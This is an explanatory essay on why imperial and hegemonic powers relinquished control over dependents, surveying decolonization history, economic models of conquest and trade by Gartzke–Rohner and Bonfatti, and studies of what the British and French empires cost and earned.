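# Why imperial and hegemonic powers relinquish control over dependents

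## What giving up control means, and the record to be explained

Until the middle of the twentieth century, empires governed a large part of the world's people. Jansen and Osterhammel (2017) estimate in *Decolonization* that about 644 million people lived in colonies, protectorates and similar dependencies in 1938. By the time they wrote, about 2 million still did, in seventeen territories. Some empires fell because their rulers lost a war. Many others shrank while the ruling state still had the stronger army. Thomas and Thompson (2018) find in *Rethinking Decolonization* that, with rare exceptions, colonial overseers had more military power than the people who ejected them. The question is why such states gave up control.

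### Dependents and the forms of control

A metropole is a state that rules or dominates another territory, as Britain ruled India. A territory is a dependent if another state makes its main decisions or can veto them.

Dependence comes in several forms. In a colony, the metropole governs under its own legal authority, as the Netherlands did in the East Indies, now Indonesia. A protectorate keeps its own ruler but leaves defence and foreign affairs to the metropole, as Brunei did with Britain until 1984 (Hack 2019, *Unfinished Decolonisation and Globalisation*). A client state is legally independent but cannot leave the arrangement. Hungary after the Second World War had its own government and eventually a seat at the United Nations, yet when it tried to leave the Soviet bloc in 1956, Moscow sent in the army, one of several such interventions (Klose, *Decolonization and Revolution*). Under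 informal dominance, the stronger state has no legal tie to the weaker one and gets its way through trade, debt and local allies.

Nineteenth-century Argentina is the usual example of informal dominance. *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) describes how, once a Latin American economy depended on foreign trade, the classes that lived off that trade worked in local politics to preserve the conditions it needed, and London rarely had to step in. Other historians have examined the Argentine record and concluded that Britain never had an informal empire there, so the case also shows how hard it is to distinguish influence from ordinary commerce.

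Colonies and protectorates are under formal control, which means legal rule over a territory. Client states and countries like Argentina are under informal control, which works through military bases, debt, trade or a friendly government. Gallagher and Robinson held that the two differ only in degree, noting how easily a territory moves from one to the other. India passed from informal to formal association with Britain and, after 1947, back to an informal one. On their reading, British governments always preferred informal control because it was cheaper, and annexed territory only when it failed. Between 1852 and 1877 Britain dominated the Boer republics of the South African interior without governing them, by shutting them off from the Indian Ocean and keeping them dependent on British ports. "Refusals to annex are no proof of reluctance to control," they wrote. Likewise, a decision to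 leave does not prove that a power wanted to give up control.

### Relinquishment and expulsion

Relinquishment means giving up control that the holder could have kept longer with some sacrifice. Japan is the clearest case of an empire losing control without that choice. Jansen and Osterhammel write that no national liberation organisation had been able to challenge Japan in its colonies before 1945; American military power destroyed the whole empire at once, and Tokyo never got to decide whether to withdraw. Italy also lost its empire through military defeat. Allied armies had taken its African colonies by 1943, and Italy renounced them in the peace treaty of 1947.

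A transfer of control from one power to another is not relinquishment either. Spain lost Cuba and the Philippines in 1898, and the United States took control of them. After the First World War, the League of Nations put Germany's colonies under the guardianship of the victors, who were supposed to prepare them for independence. Klose says Britain and France simply absorbed theirs.

Most cases lie in between. The Netherlands tried to retake Indonesia by force and began to leave in December 1949, partly because the United States threatened to stop its Marshall Plan aid. France gave up Indochina after losing the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Portugal fought in three African territories from 1961 until a revolution at home in 1974 removed the dictatorship that had insisted on the wars. These governments withdrew under heavy pressure, but no army from the colonies was marching on Amsterdam,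 Paris or Lisbon, and in principle each state could have fought on by accepting heavier losses.

This definition seems far too generous, since it counts almost any retreat short of foreign occupation as a choice, so relinquishment is better treated as a matter of degree. Cases differ in the burden of staying another year (in money, lives, foreign aid and political trouble) and in how much the dependent was still worth to its holder. The proposed explanations of withdrawal mostly concern one of these two quantities, or who in the metropole got to weigh them.

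### From the American revolutions to the Soviet collapse

Klose divides the end of colonial rule into four phases. In the first, between 1776 and 1826, most European colonies in the Americas broke away. Thirteen British colonies became the United States, Haiti followed in 1804 and Brazil in 1822, and by 1826 Spain had lost its mainland empire from Mexico to Chile. About a dozen new states emerged, most of them after wars, and everywhere except Haiti power passed to people of European descent.

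The British settler colonies of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa gained self-government more slowly, in steps from 1839 to 1931, and ended as sovereign states. Britain granted these steps to keep the colonies in the empire and make them share the cost of running it. It had learned from the American Revolution that reform from above could prevent a revolt, but the reforms eventually led to independence.

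Klose dates the third phase from 1914 to 1975, but nearly all of the change came after 1945. The colonial world was at its largest between the wars.

His last phase runs from 1985 to 1991. Moscow first stopped propping up the governments of its client states in East Central Europe. The Soviet Union itself then broke into fifteen states, an outcome that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader whose reforms began the process, had not intended. Jansen and Osterhammel dispute that this phase belongs in the same series, because the Soviet republics had no worldwide movement behind them, race played little part, and local people already held far more of the high offices than they ever had in the overseas empires. Their objection concerns the republics. In the client states, a metropole with its troops in place chose to stop using them, and that is relinquishment however the Soviet breakup is classified.

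The main wave of decolonization after 1945 was very fast. In 1945 Africa had three independent states, leaving aside white-ruled South Africa. By 1960 it had 27, by Klose's count, and seventeen African colonies became independent in that year alone. The United Nations grew from 51 members at its foundation in 1945 to 82 in 1957 and 144 in 1975. Some of the new members were European states that had missed the founding, but the number of colonies also fell, by Jansen and Osterhammel's count, from 163 in 1913 to 68 in 1965 and 33 in 1995. Europeans had been building these empires since about 1500, and thirty years after the war only fragments and a few late cases such as Rhodesia and Namibia remained.

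UN membership is only a rough proxy for the number of new states. *Increases in UN membership, 1946 to present* shows twelve of the fifteen Soviet successor states joining in 1991 and 1992. The other three did not join then because Ukraine and Byelorussia had held their own seats since the 1940s and Russia took over the Soviet seat.

Hardly anyone in the metropoles expected this pace. After the war, British and French leaders thought they could hand power to trustworthy local politicians over several decades. According to Jansen and Osterhammel, colonial experts who accepted that rule in Asia was ending almost unanimously expected it to last in Africa. Not everyone under colonial rule wanted a separate state. Thomas and Thompson stress that many people who rejected colonialism, especially in French-speaking Africa, asked for political inclusion and social entitlements within the empire. They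 warn against interpreting this history from its known outcome.

### Timing, manner and what survived

Jansen and Osterhammel call it naive to ask why overseas empires ended at all. They would rather ask why the process began when it did, and why it turned violent in some places but stayed peaceful in others. The record also raises the question of why control so often continued after legal rule ended.

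Strang's *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987* (1991) provides the most systematic evidence on timing, covering the breakdown of the Western overseas empires over nearly five centuries. He found that the rate of decolonization varied greatly between historical periods but hardly at all with the age of the dependency. If colonies had become independent by slowly acquiring the schools, towns and politicians that make independence possible, older colonies would have left at a higher rate than younger ones in any period. Strang concludes that the main causes lay outside the individual dependency: the presence of a dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial argument, and the spread of independence from one territory to the next.

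That inference has a gap, because a world war or a slump can stir up resistance in many colonies within the same few years. The dates would then cluster even though the pressure came from inside each colony. The finding still counts heavily against any explanation in which each territory's timing is independent of the others'.

Even a single empire left its dependents in different ways. Britain left Burma and Ceylon in 1948 while using force to hold Malaya, with its rubber plantations and tin mines. Ghana became independent largely peacefully in 1957, but in the same decade Britain fought a brutal war in Kenya. France handed over power gradually in West Africa but fought for almost eight years in Algeria. Klose attributes much of the difference to white settlers, who insisted on minority rule and demanded troops to defend it. A theory based only on the metropole's overall strength or its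 values would predict similar conduct across its empire, so it cannot fully explain these differences. Negotiated exits could also go terribly wrong, as in the partition of India in 1947, which produced about 15 million refugees and expellees.

Egypt is a good early example of influence surviving the end of formal control. Britain made it a protectorate in 1914 and recognised it as formally independent in 1922. Hack summarises the historian John Darwin's view that Britain gave up the burden of managing Egyptian politics but kept what it cared about: imperial communications, external defence, foreign policy and its financial interests. A 1936 treaty confirmed Britain's right to bases at Suez. Britain's close defence ties with the Gulf states also outlasted its protectorates there, which ended in 1971.

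But informal control did not always survive. When British forces left Aden in 1967, no friendly elite was firmly in charge, and the territory became a state with Soviet and Chinese support. Darwin and his teacher John Gallagher both argue that Britain kept less influence after 1945 than it had hoped because its economy was too weak to sustain it. Sometimes, then, a metropole exchanged one instrument of control for a cheaper one, and sometimes it lost control altogether. A cause that explains the exchange may have little to do with the loss.

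### Three families of causes

Historians commonly sort the causes by where they arise. Metropolitan theories emphasize developments inside the ruling state, including falling returns from holding territory, the cost of empire to the treasury, and domestic struggles over who gains, who pays and who can block a withdrawal. Peripheral theories emphasize developments in the dependents, where resistance grew and metropoles lost their collaborators, the local elites and officials through whom they had governed cheaply. International theories emphasize conditions outside any single empire, particularly the spread of norms against colonial rule and competition for clients among rival powers.

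Overstretch means having commitments that cost more to defend than the state's economy can support. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because the economic weakness is domestic but foreign rivals make defence expensive. The usual remedy is retrenchment, in which a state in relative decline deliberately cuts its foreign commitments.

Jansen and Osterhammel distinguish five accounts in the literature, each of which explains one part of the record well and another badly. In the "transfer of power" account, European administrators carried out a plan to prepare colonies for self-government. This fits the British settler colonies but explains little about Algeria. The "national liberation" account attributes independence to the colonised, which makes sense of Indochina but leaves it unclear why territories with very different political movements became free in the same few years. In the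 "neocolonialism" account, business no longer needed direct rule to make its profits. That would explain why informal control survived, but not why Portugal fought for thirteen years to keep its colonies. In the "unburdening" account, governments shed possessions that had become costly and embarrassing, but it is unclear why the burden became intolerable when it did. The "world politics" account treats superpower rivalry as decisive. This explains the timing well, but not the differences between Ghana and Kenya, since the rivalry was the same for both.

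Most historians therefore combine metropolitan, peripheral and international explanations. Klose describes the end of colonial rule as the product of all three forces acting on one another, and Gallagher had insisted on much the same mixture for Britain. Historians still disagree about how much weight each deserves. Hack complains that Gallagher gave the colonial part the least weight and treated the colonised as minor figures in their own liberation.

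The question has come up again because of artificial intelligence. Some writers think AI could give one state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and to keep that position. Past metropoles had rivals and needed soldiers and local collaborators, but a state with such a lead might have no serious rival and need far fewer people to control a dependent. If the pressures that led past powers to give up control worked only in combination, removing one or two might be enough for a state never to do so. If any one of them could be enough by itself, it matters a great deal which ones would remain.

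## How economic growth can make conquest not worth the effort

A government can give up a colony because it can no longer afford to hold it, or because the same money and labour would earn more elsewhere. In the second case, the metropole could be richer and better armed than ever. The political scientist Erik Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner proposed a model of this second kind in 2011 to explain both the waves in which empires grew and shrank over the centuries and the near-disappearance of conquest by strong states in recent decades.

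### Production against conquest

The model has two countries, a potential metropole N and a potential dependent S. N has one unit of effort, roughly its people's working time, and splits it between production at home, L, and conquest and occupation, F, so that L + F = 1. Its payoff is

V = αL^a·K_N^b + [½ + θ(ρ_N·F − ρ_S·D_S)]·K_S

The part before the plus sign is N's output at home. K_N is N's capital and α is its productivity, which rises as the economy grows. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to extra effort and extra capital, respectively. Because a is below 1, each additional hour of work at home adds a little less output than the hour before.

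The rest of the formula is what N takes from S. K_S is the wealth an occupier can seize, such as land, minerals and capital, and the square bracket is the share of it that N gets. The share starts at one half and rises with N's effort, F, multiplied by its occupation effectiveness, ρ_N, the control over a population that N gains per unit of effort. It falls with S's defence effort, D_S, multiplied by the effectiveness of S's fighters, ρ_S. θ sets how far these two products move the share.

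N does best when the last bit of effort adds as much at home as it would abroad. An extra unit of conquest always brings in the same amount, θ·ρ_N·K_S, while an extra unit of production brings in less and less as L grows. The two are equal when

L = [a·α·K_N^b / (θ·ρ_N·K_S)]^(1/(1−a))

N puts effort into conquest only when ρ_N exceeds a·α·K_N^b / (θ·K_S). Otherwise, it puts all its effort into production and conquers nothing. A more productive, better-equipped home economy raises this threshold, and a wealthier target lowers it.

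The formula for L does not include S's defence. Resistance reduces N's takings, but by the same amount however hard N tries, so it gives N no reason to try less. In this model, a rebellion can reduce the imperial effort only if it also makes N's soldiers and officials less effective.

### Why growth pulls effort home

Growth raises productivity, α, which makes work at home more rewarding. But a more productive country can also build better weapons, which makes its occupiers more effective (a higher ρ_N) and conquest more attractive. Gartzke and Rohner assume that ρ_N = k·α^m, where k is the state of military technology and m is how much of the gain in productivity carries over into control of a population. They set m below 1, so growth raises ρ_N proportionally less than α. If m is one half, for example, an economy has to become four times as productive before its occupiers become twice as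 effective.

The reasoning is that as wages rise, modern armies replace people with machines, which are good at destroying other armies but much less useful for patrolling villages or collecting taxes. Populations under attack also adapt. Gartzke and Rohner cite the Indians of New England, who after heavy early defeats avoided the pitched battles that Europeans always won.

Under this assumption, L is proportional to α to the power (1−m)/(1−a). If m is below 1, growth shifts effort from conquest to the home economy. If m equals 1, growth doesn't change how effort is divided, and if m is above 1, richer states conquer more.

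The following hypothetical example, calculated for this reference, illustrates how large the effect can be. Let a = b = 0.5, K_N = 1, K_S = 3, θ = 0.4 and m = 0.5, with ρ_N = 0.3 when α = 0.5. Productivity then doubles, and S does not resist.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation effectiveness, ρ_N | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Effort in production, L | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Effort in conquest, F | 0.52 | 0.04 |
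| Output at home | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Share of S's wealth taken | 56% | 51% |
| Payoff with the empire | 2.03 | 2.50 |
| Payoff without any empire | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gain from having the empire | 1.53 | 1.50 |

N's army is about 40 per cent more effective at the end than at the beginning, and N uses it far less. Another 4 per cent of growth would bring F to zero.

In the same formula, a military breakthrough that raises k can lift ρ_N above the threshold, so a state that had left its neighbours alone starts to conquer them. Growth then raises the threshold faster than it raises ρ_N, and the advantage gradually disappears. Gartzke and Rohner explain cycles of empire this way.

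The theory is also hardest to test here, because any expansion can be attributed to a shock to k, and any contraction to the gradual effect of growth, unless somebody measures occupation effectiveness separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Growth does not appear to have drawn effort away from conquest in the nineteenth century. Bonfatti and Coşar (2024), in *Rise and Fall of Empires in the Industrial Era*, compared thirteen empires between 1830 and 1913 and found a correlation of 0.59 between industrial output per head in 1913 and the change in an empire's size. Mostly the industrial states expanded, while less industrial powers such as Spain, Portugal, China and Turkey stagnated or shrank. The Gartzke–Rohner model can fit this evidence only if m was in effect above 1 for most of a century, or if k jumped repeatedly.

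The record after 1945 fits the model better. Portugal, one of the least industrialized of the remaining colonial powers, fought to keep its colonies until 1974, long after richer Britain, France and Belgium had given up most of their territories. But Portugal was also a dictatorship for almost all of that time, so its poverty may not have been the reason it held on.

### Fixed costs and the half share

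In the example, conquest declines smoothly as the economy grows, but most of the European empires were gone within thirty years. Gartzke and Rohner therefore add a fixed cost, W, which N pays whenever it holds any colonies. W could include a navy able to reach distant coasts or a colonial ministry at home, since neither gets much cheaper when a few territories leave. N now compares keeping the whole empire with having none, and it gives up all its colonies together once the gain from holding them falls below W. Each departure also leaves fewer colonies to share the overhead, which makes the remaining ones more expensive to administer.

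Growth may not push the gain below W. A state with an empire puts only part of its effort into production, so it benefits less from a rise in productivity than a state that puts all its effort into production at home. This lowers the relative value of empire. But when N fights less, S also defends itself less, which helps N keep its share. Gartzke and Rohner find that the combined effect can be positive or negative. Growth reduces the gain when productivity and capital at home are low, and when the target is rich and the occupier effective.

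The ½ in the payoff formula creates a larger difficulty. It gives N half of S's wealth as a starting point, and N loses that half only if it makes no colonial effort at all. At α = 1 in the table, N puts 4 per cent of its effort into conquest and still takes 51 per cent of S's wealth. (In the model, S's best reply at these values is not to resist, unless its fighters are about three times as effective as N's, assuming labour and capital matter equally in S's production.) Conquest effort has fallen by more than nine tenths, but the gain from having the empire has fallen by about 2 per cent. Growth would make N give up the empire only if W were between 1.50 and 1.53.

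Taken literally, the formula describes a metropole that holds a rich dependent with almost no effort, which fits successful informal control much better than relinquishment. Starting N's share at zero would fix this. N's best choice of L would stay the same, because the ½ is a constant, but the gain from the empire would fall from about 0.03 to almost nothing, and even a small fixed cost would end the empire. The verbal argument still holds after this change, and arguably needs it, but it then depends on the empirical claim that a state which barely tries to control a territory gets barely anything from it. Britain's influence in Egypt after 1922 shows that this is not always so.

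### Nationalism as a cost

Gartzke and Rohner discuss two ways nationalism could be connected to the end of empire. Nationalist movements may have been a by-product, with new elites taking up the cause to secure power after independence once it was clear that colonies were not economically sustainable. Or the movements may have driven the colonisers out. Both explanations are compatible with the model. Motivated insurgents fight harder, which raises ρ_S, as in the Cuban revolution. Strikes, sabotage and refusal to cooperate lower ρ_N, as in Gandhi's civil disobedience campaign in India. If ρ_N falls below the threshold, the metropole does better to leave.

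They argue that empires ended mainly because strong states stopped wanting territory, at least for extracting wealth, and that nationalism only sped up the process. By their account, nationalism had spread around the globe by the 1930s, but the colonial empires lasted another generation. States have also kept occupying territory against strong nationalist resistance when they thought they had sufficient reason, as in Chechnya, Iraq and Palestine.

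The model can't support that ranking. L depends on the ratio of α to ρ_N, so a fall in occupation effectiveness affects L in the same way as a rise in productivity. In the worked example, a drop in ρ_N from 0.30 to 0.21 without any growth cuts conquest effort from 0.52 to 0.04, as doubling productivity did. Anyone who observes only the withdrawal can't tell which of the two happened. The timing argument isn't decisive either, since growth had been under way for a century before the empires fell.

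In the model, nationalism only makes control harder, but it can also make the metropole's own public value a territory more. France in Algeria and the Portuguese dictatorship in Africa fought for places that many people at home regarded as part of the nation. K_S leaves this out because it includes only land, minerals and capital. It also includes a dependent's wealth as though an occupier could simply take it, but mines and plantations are worth little to an occupier if nobody will work in them. A boycott therefore reduces the value of the prize as well as the occupier's effectiveness, and the formula includes only the second effect.

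### The imperialists' trade dilemma

So far N has had no rivals. Gartzke and Rohner's second argument treats competition between industrial states as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by making a certain move whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both make it than if neither does. Suppose two industrial states need raw materials from the same regions. If both leave those regions open, each can buy what it needs. If one seizes a region and closes it, it gets a privileged supply and the other loses access, so the other has a reason to seize colonies too. Both then pay for armies and administrators to secure goods they could have bought.

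Open markets reverse this. A state that can buy rubber or copper from anyone does not need to own the places that produce them, and when strong states lose interest in conquest, the others need not fear that a rival will shut them out. But in a strict prisoner's dilemma no state would open its empire first, so something has to change the payoffs. In Gartzke and Rohner's account, economic growth does this by making conquest unprofitable.

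Bonfatti's (2012) *Trade and the Pattern of European Imperialism, 1492-2000* works out the trade side in much more detail. The model has two industrial countries and a potential colony that produces only raw materials. Annexing the colony gives an imperial power control of the colony's trade policy and nothing else. If independent, the colony would trade with both countries, because competition between them lowers the price of manufactures. An imperial power always closes the colony to its rival, so that its own manufactures fetch a higher price there.

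Bonfatti divides the gain from empire into an offensive part, the better price a country gets by shutting its rival out, and a defensive part, the loss it avoids by keeping the rival from doing the same. Both depend on how evenly industry is spread. In the model, each country has one unit of raw materials and a stock of manufactures, between 1 and 2, that measures its industrial development. The price of manufactures is a trading area's total supply of raw materials divided by its total supply of manufactures. A country with y manufactures facing a price p has welfare of (1 + p·y)/(2√p).

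If Britain and France each have 2 units of manufactures, each has a welfare of 1.443 under open trade (the arithmetic is again this reference's own). If one annexes the colony, its welfare rises to 1.500, while the other's falls to 1.414 and the colony's falls from 0.577 to 0.500. Both therefore have a reason to annex the colony first. If France instead has only 1 unit, Britain's welfare is 1.500 under either open trade or a closed empire, because open trade already gives it the whole colonial market. Its welfare would still fall to 1.414 if France took the colony.

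In Bonfatti's model, annexation costs money, and if two countries both deploy forces to compete for a colony, they also fight a costly war. When the two are evenly matched, the result can be war followed by conquest, which Bonfatti identifies with the periods from 1492 to 1770 and from 1880 to 1938. A clear industrial leader instead keeps a navy strong enough to stop anyone else from annexing the colony, and does not annex it itself. Bonfatti identifies this with the period from 1830 to 1880, when Britain had no serious colonial competitor, added relatively little territory to the empire it governed directly, and conceded self-government to most of its settler colonies. The result fits Gallagher and Robinson's picture of a Britain that preferred informal control. It also implies that dominance can allow a state to give up formal rule without losing anything it values.

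### When industrial countries trade with each other

Bonfatti explains why empires ended by changing what the industrial countries make in the model. In the simpler version, British and French manufactures are identical. If Britain wants to keep French goods out of its colony, it must also keep them out of Britain, because cheap French goods at home would lower the price throughout the empire. Britain loses nothing by doing this, because it has no use for French manufactures identical to its own.

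In the twentieth century, manufactured goods became more varied, and industrial countries began to sell large quantities of them to one another. Shutting out a rival now means giving up products that people at home want. Once goods differ enough, that loss outweighs the gain from a captive colonial market at every level of competition, so countries neither fight colonial wars nor build empires.

Bonfatti's model equates the value of controlling a dependent with the value of monopolizing its trade, and he acknowledges that this leaves out a lot. He assumes that the gains from seized land and colonial officials' salaries were small compared with those from trade. He also holds the cost of administering a colony fixed, which rules out rising resistance, and allows tariffs to be only zero or prohibitive. He lists Algeria and the Portuguese colonies among the clear exceptions to the view that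 empires ended because they stopped being profitable.

In Bonfatti and Coşar's later model, an empire lowers the cost of trade between an industrial metropole and its agricultural colonies through a common currency, language and legal system. The metropole captures the gains by taxing the colonies as heavily as it can without provoking a revolt, and it adds territories until the benefit of one more equals the cost of governing and policing it. When only a few countries have industry, each trades heavily with agricultural regions, so large empires are worthwhile. As industry spreads, colonies buy manufactures from more suppliers and industrial countries buy more from one another. Empires do not help trade between industrial countries, so they shrink and eventually break up.

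Most colonies made up a tiny part of their metropole's trade, but Bonfatti and Coşar argue that trade could still explain why Britain and France wanted so much of tropical Africa. In their account, a metropole annexes a territory if the additional gain exceeds the additional cost. The gain could be very small, but so could the cost, particularly since the metropole had already paid for the navy to protect more important places.

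Their reply raises another difficulty, because if metropoles added territories at the margin, one would expect them to give up the marginal ones first. In 1913 India bought as many British exports as Germany and the United States combined. Yet Britain left India in 1947, a decade before it left Ghana and well before it left most of its African colonies, many of which hardly mattered to British trade. The model makes no prediction about the order of departure because it treats all agricultural territories as alike, but this reasoning gets India, the largest case, wrong. France is easier to fit, since Algeria was its fourth most important export market in 1913 and the African colony it fought hardest to keep.

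Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2022), as Bonfatti and Coşar describe their work, offer a competing economic account of the same long record, starting from falling trade costs. In their account, empires also form in response to expanding trade, but trade never makes them too large. Empires break up because one government provides the same public services to populations that want different ones, and this becomes more wasteful as the empire grows. International institutions can then keep trade open while smaller states provide the services. On this view, metropoles let go when they found a less wasteful way to secure open trade, the one benefit of empire. Bonfatti and Coşar think the value of empire for trade itself declined, and they point to British trade statistics in which two-way trade in similar goods was already growing before the twentieth century. The two explanations could both be true.

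### Growing populations and outside markets

In all of these models the important changes take place in the metropole or in world trade. Grossman and Iyigun (1997), in *Population Increase and the End of Colonialism*, looked instead at how people in the colonies divided their time between productive work and subversion, which can include anything from seizing property to joining an insurgency. Population growth under colonial rule raised the individual's expected gain from subversion. As more people turned to it, the colonies became less profitable and eventually a net burden on the metropoles. Grossman and Iyigun apply this to the large colonies in Africa and Southeast Asia, all of which the European powers gave up between 1946 and 1976.

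Land was presumably limited, so more workers meant lower earnings and less to lose by rebelling. In a companion model, *The Profitability of Colonialism*, the metropolitan government anticipates such behaviour and restricts investment in the colony to maximise net profit, given that local people may try to take some of the returns. Together, the models suggest a trap for the coloniser, because investment that would raise productivity might also keep people at work, but the government holds it back to protect its profit.

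Under this explanation, unlike Gartzke and Rohner's, a metropole could leave without having grown at all. But the explanation has trouble with the timing of decolonization. Populations grew at different rates and on very different amounts of land, so colonies should have become unprofitable at different dates. Strang, however, found that the rate of decolonization depended much more on the historical period than on the individual dependency. Population growth might have been common enough across Africa and Asia to produce this clustering, but it can't easily explain why thinly and densely settled territories became independent so close together.

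Bonfatti has also modelled the colony's side, where relinquishment is a concession. In *The Sustainability of Empire in Global Perspective* (2012), the mother country uses its control of policy to take part of the colony's wealth, and the colony can stage a successful revolution at a cost that varies unpredictably. When that cost is low, the coloniser has to grant independence. In an earlier version, his 2008 paper on world factor endowments, the coloniser keeps the cost high by threatening to stop trading with a colony that rebels. The threat weakens when a third country offers a good alternative market for the colony's goods, so the growth of other economies can free a dependent even if the coloniser's army and its desire for empire are unchanged.

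## What empires cost and earned

If an imperial power lets a dependent go once it is worth less than the effort of holding it, the decline in value should be visible in financial records. Adam Smith questioned the value of colonies in the 1770s, and in 1793 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham urged France to free its colonies. Since the 1980s economic historians have used company records, budgets and trade statistics to try to settle whether empires were profitable. They still disagree about whether Britain, which had the largest empire, made or lost money on it.

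### British taxpayers and shareholders

*Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), by Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback, compares the profits of 482 British-owned firms operating at home, in the empire and in foreign countries from 1860 to 1912. Balachandran (1990) sets out the method and figures in *Imperialism*. Until the early 1880s, empire firms in most industries earned more than the others. They then earned less than both other groups until the early 1900s, and in the last decade of the period they did slightly better than firms at home. The empire received between a third and two fifths of British overseas investment, and colonies without self-government received only a tenth.

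Taxpayers did worse. Defence cost each British resident just over £1 a year, more than people paid in other developed countries, while most colonies paid less than comparable independent states. Davis and Huttenback assumed that without an empire, Britain would have spent as much as France or Germany, saving £0.63 a head. Adding direct subsidies, cheap loans and the work of the Crown Agents, who bought goods and placed loans for colonial governments, brought their total to £0.95 a head per year.

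Davis and Huttenback then searched the shareholder registers of 260 firms to see who had gained from the empire. Landed and titled families, other elites and London businessmen had the strongest preference for empire shares, while the middle classes paid a disproportionate part of the taxes. They concluded that the empire transferred income from the middle classes to the upper classes. On these figures, a country could lose money on an empire that was a good investment for some of its richest citizens.

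O'Brien (1988), in *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846-1914*, concluded that imperial defence was a heavy burden on British taxpayers and that the spending was neither necessary nor sufficient for economic growth. He called the empire a costly alternative to social reform and structural change at home. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2024), a free-market think tank, thinks it quite possible that Britain made a net loss on its empire, and notes that Britain's main trading partners were other industrialising countries.

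### How much of the navy belonged to the empire

Most of the £0.95 is defence spending, so the result depends on what Britain would have spent on defence without colonies. Balachandran thinks France and Germany are the wrong comparison. They expected to fight on land and relied on conscripts, whereas Britain was an island that depended on sea trade and recruited volunteers. It would have needed an expensive navy even without colonies, and some of the extra spending may have been what it paid to avoid conscription. Balachandran also doubts that Britain defended Canada as a favour to Canadians, because giving it up would have signalled weakness to every potential enemy. He accepts that the empire raised British military spending, though by less than Davis and Huttenback suppose.

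Offer (1993) argues in *The British Empire, 1870-1914* that British defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. In his view, the unequal sharing of the burden reflected the different needs of the empire's members, much as it does in an alliance. He also criticises how Davis and Huttenback derived investors' returns from company accounts.

Some costs of empire do not appear in a defence budget. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura (1998), in *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas*, argue that preoccupation with the empire kept British governments from building the alliances and the army that might have deterred Germany before 1914. If so, the empire cost Britain far more than £0.95 a head, but nobody can calculate how much more, because the war might have happened anyway. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura concede that defence does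 not fit easily into a cost-benefit calculation.

### What the colonies would have bought anyway

Britain also gained from trade with its colonies, but it is hard to know how much of that trade depended on British rule. The economic historian Michael Edelstein assumed that independent colonies would have grown more slowly and put higher tariffs on British goods. He therefore estimated that losing political control would have cost Britain between 1.6 and 4.3 per cent of national income in 1870, and between 4.9 and 6.5 per cent in 1913.

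O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura treat these figures as upper limits, because Edelstein also assumed that the workers and capital producing for the colonies would otherwise have produced nothing. Spanish exporters recovered quickly after losing their protected markets in Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines in 1898, and British exporters were presumably more adaptable. The two scholars think the net gain from trade with the empire may have been as low as 2 per cent of national product.

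National income was about £35 a head in 1870 and £50 in 1913. On a rough conversion, Edelstein's range is worth £0.56 to £1.50 a head in 1870 and £2.45 to £3.25 in 1913, while 2 per cent is worth £0.70 in 1870 and £1.00 in 1913. The average annual cost was £0.95 a head, so the empire roughly broke even on the 2 per cent estimate and made a large profit by 1913 on Edelstein's. The choice between them depends on how a self-governing India would have set its tariffs in 1913, which archival evidence cannot settle.

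Cain (1998), in *Was it Worth Having?*, finds the debate too narrow. Victorians who argued about the cost of empire were also arguing about what kind of society Britain should become, and he thinks modern historians could learn from them.

### French budgets and French firms

Jacques Marseille found in 1984 that the French colonies ran persistent trade deficits. Because a territory that imports more than it exports has to cover the difference with money from outside, he inferred that France had sent them large public and private transfers. He argued that this capital would have earned more at home, and that the protected colonial market slowed the modernization of the French economy by sheltering declining industries, above all cotton textiles.

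Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues (2024), in *Colonialism on the Cheap*, measured transfers between France and its colonies directly, using French budgets, records of colonial loans and data on investment through the Paris stock exchange. Between 1833 and 1962, French public spending on the empire came to 1.3 per cent of GDP, and 82 per cent of it was military. Development aid was only 0.2 per cent of GDP. The money that the French military spent locally, notably during the wars in Indochina and Algeria, covered most of the colonies' deficits. After allowing for this, Cogneau and colleagues found that money had drained from the colonies to France on a scale comparable with the drain from British India.

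They measured that drain as a residual, so it includes any error in the other items, and they say their estimates of private investment are imprecise. The military total isn't purely a cost of empire, because it includes the cost of soldiers from the colonies who served in the French army, many of them in Europe during the First World War.

Huillery (2014) found in *The Black Man's Burden* that French West Africa took 0.29 per cent of French public expenditure, with 0.24 points going to the military and central administration and 0.05 to development. France supplied about 2 per cent of the territory's public revenue, and Africans had to pay for expensive French officials. Opalo, in *Africans Covered 98% of the Cost of Administering Colonial French West Africa*, quotes her conclusion that the territory cost France little between 1844 and 1957.

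These budgets leave out what firms earned. *Measuring extractive institutions* (2020) uses archival prices to estimate how much French trading companies, which faced little competition as buyers, underpaid African producers. Producers received a small fraction of the competitive price and lost almost 2 per cent of GDP a year. According to Cogneau and colleagues, French development aid averaged 1.9 per cent of colonial GDP. The two figures cover different territories, but they suggest that trading companies could take out about as much through low prices as French taxpayers put in.

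### Tariff preferences and who gained from them

Firms could also profit from preferential tariffs, which charge less on goods from inside the empire than on foreign goods. Until recently, historians had studied these policies only one empire at a time. In *The political economy of imperial trade policies*, Bonfatti, Facchini and colleagues (2026) assemble a dataset covering seven empires and 127 colonies from 1815 to 1960. It records, for every five-year interval, whether the metropole favoured the colony's goods, whether the colony favoured the metropole's, and whether the two shared a common external tariff.

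Trade preferences within empires varied over time and from one empire to another. Britain abolished its preferences by 1860, when its manufacturers had little to fear from competitors, and the Dutch followed in 1872. France opened its colonies to foreign goods in the 1850s and 1860s, then brought the most important ones inside its own tariff wall between 1885 and 1892. After the slump of the early 1930s, Britain and its colonies favoured each other's goods again, but by the late 1950s very few British colonies still gave British products any preference. France dismantled its system more slowly, mainly under foreign pressure, and Portugal largely kept its preferences.

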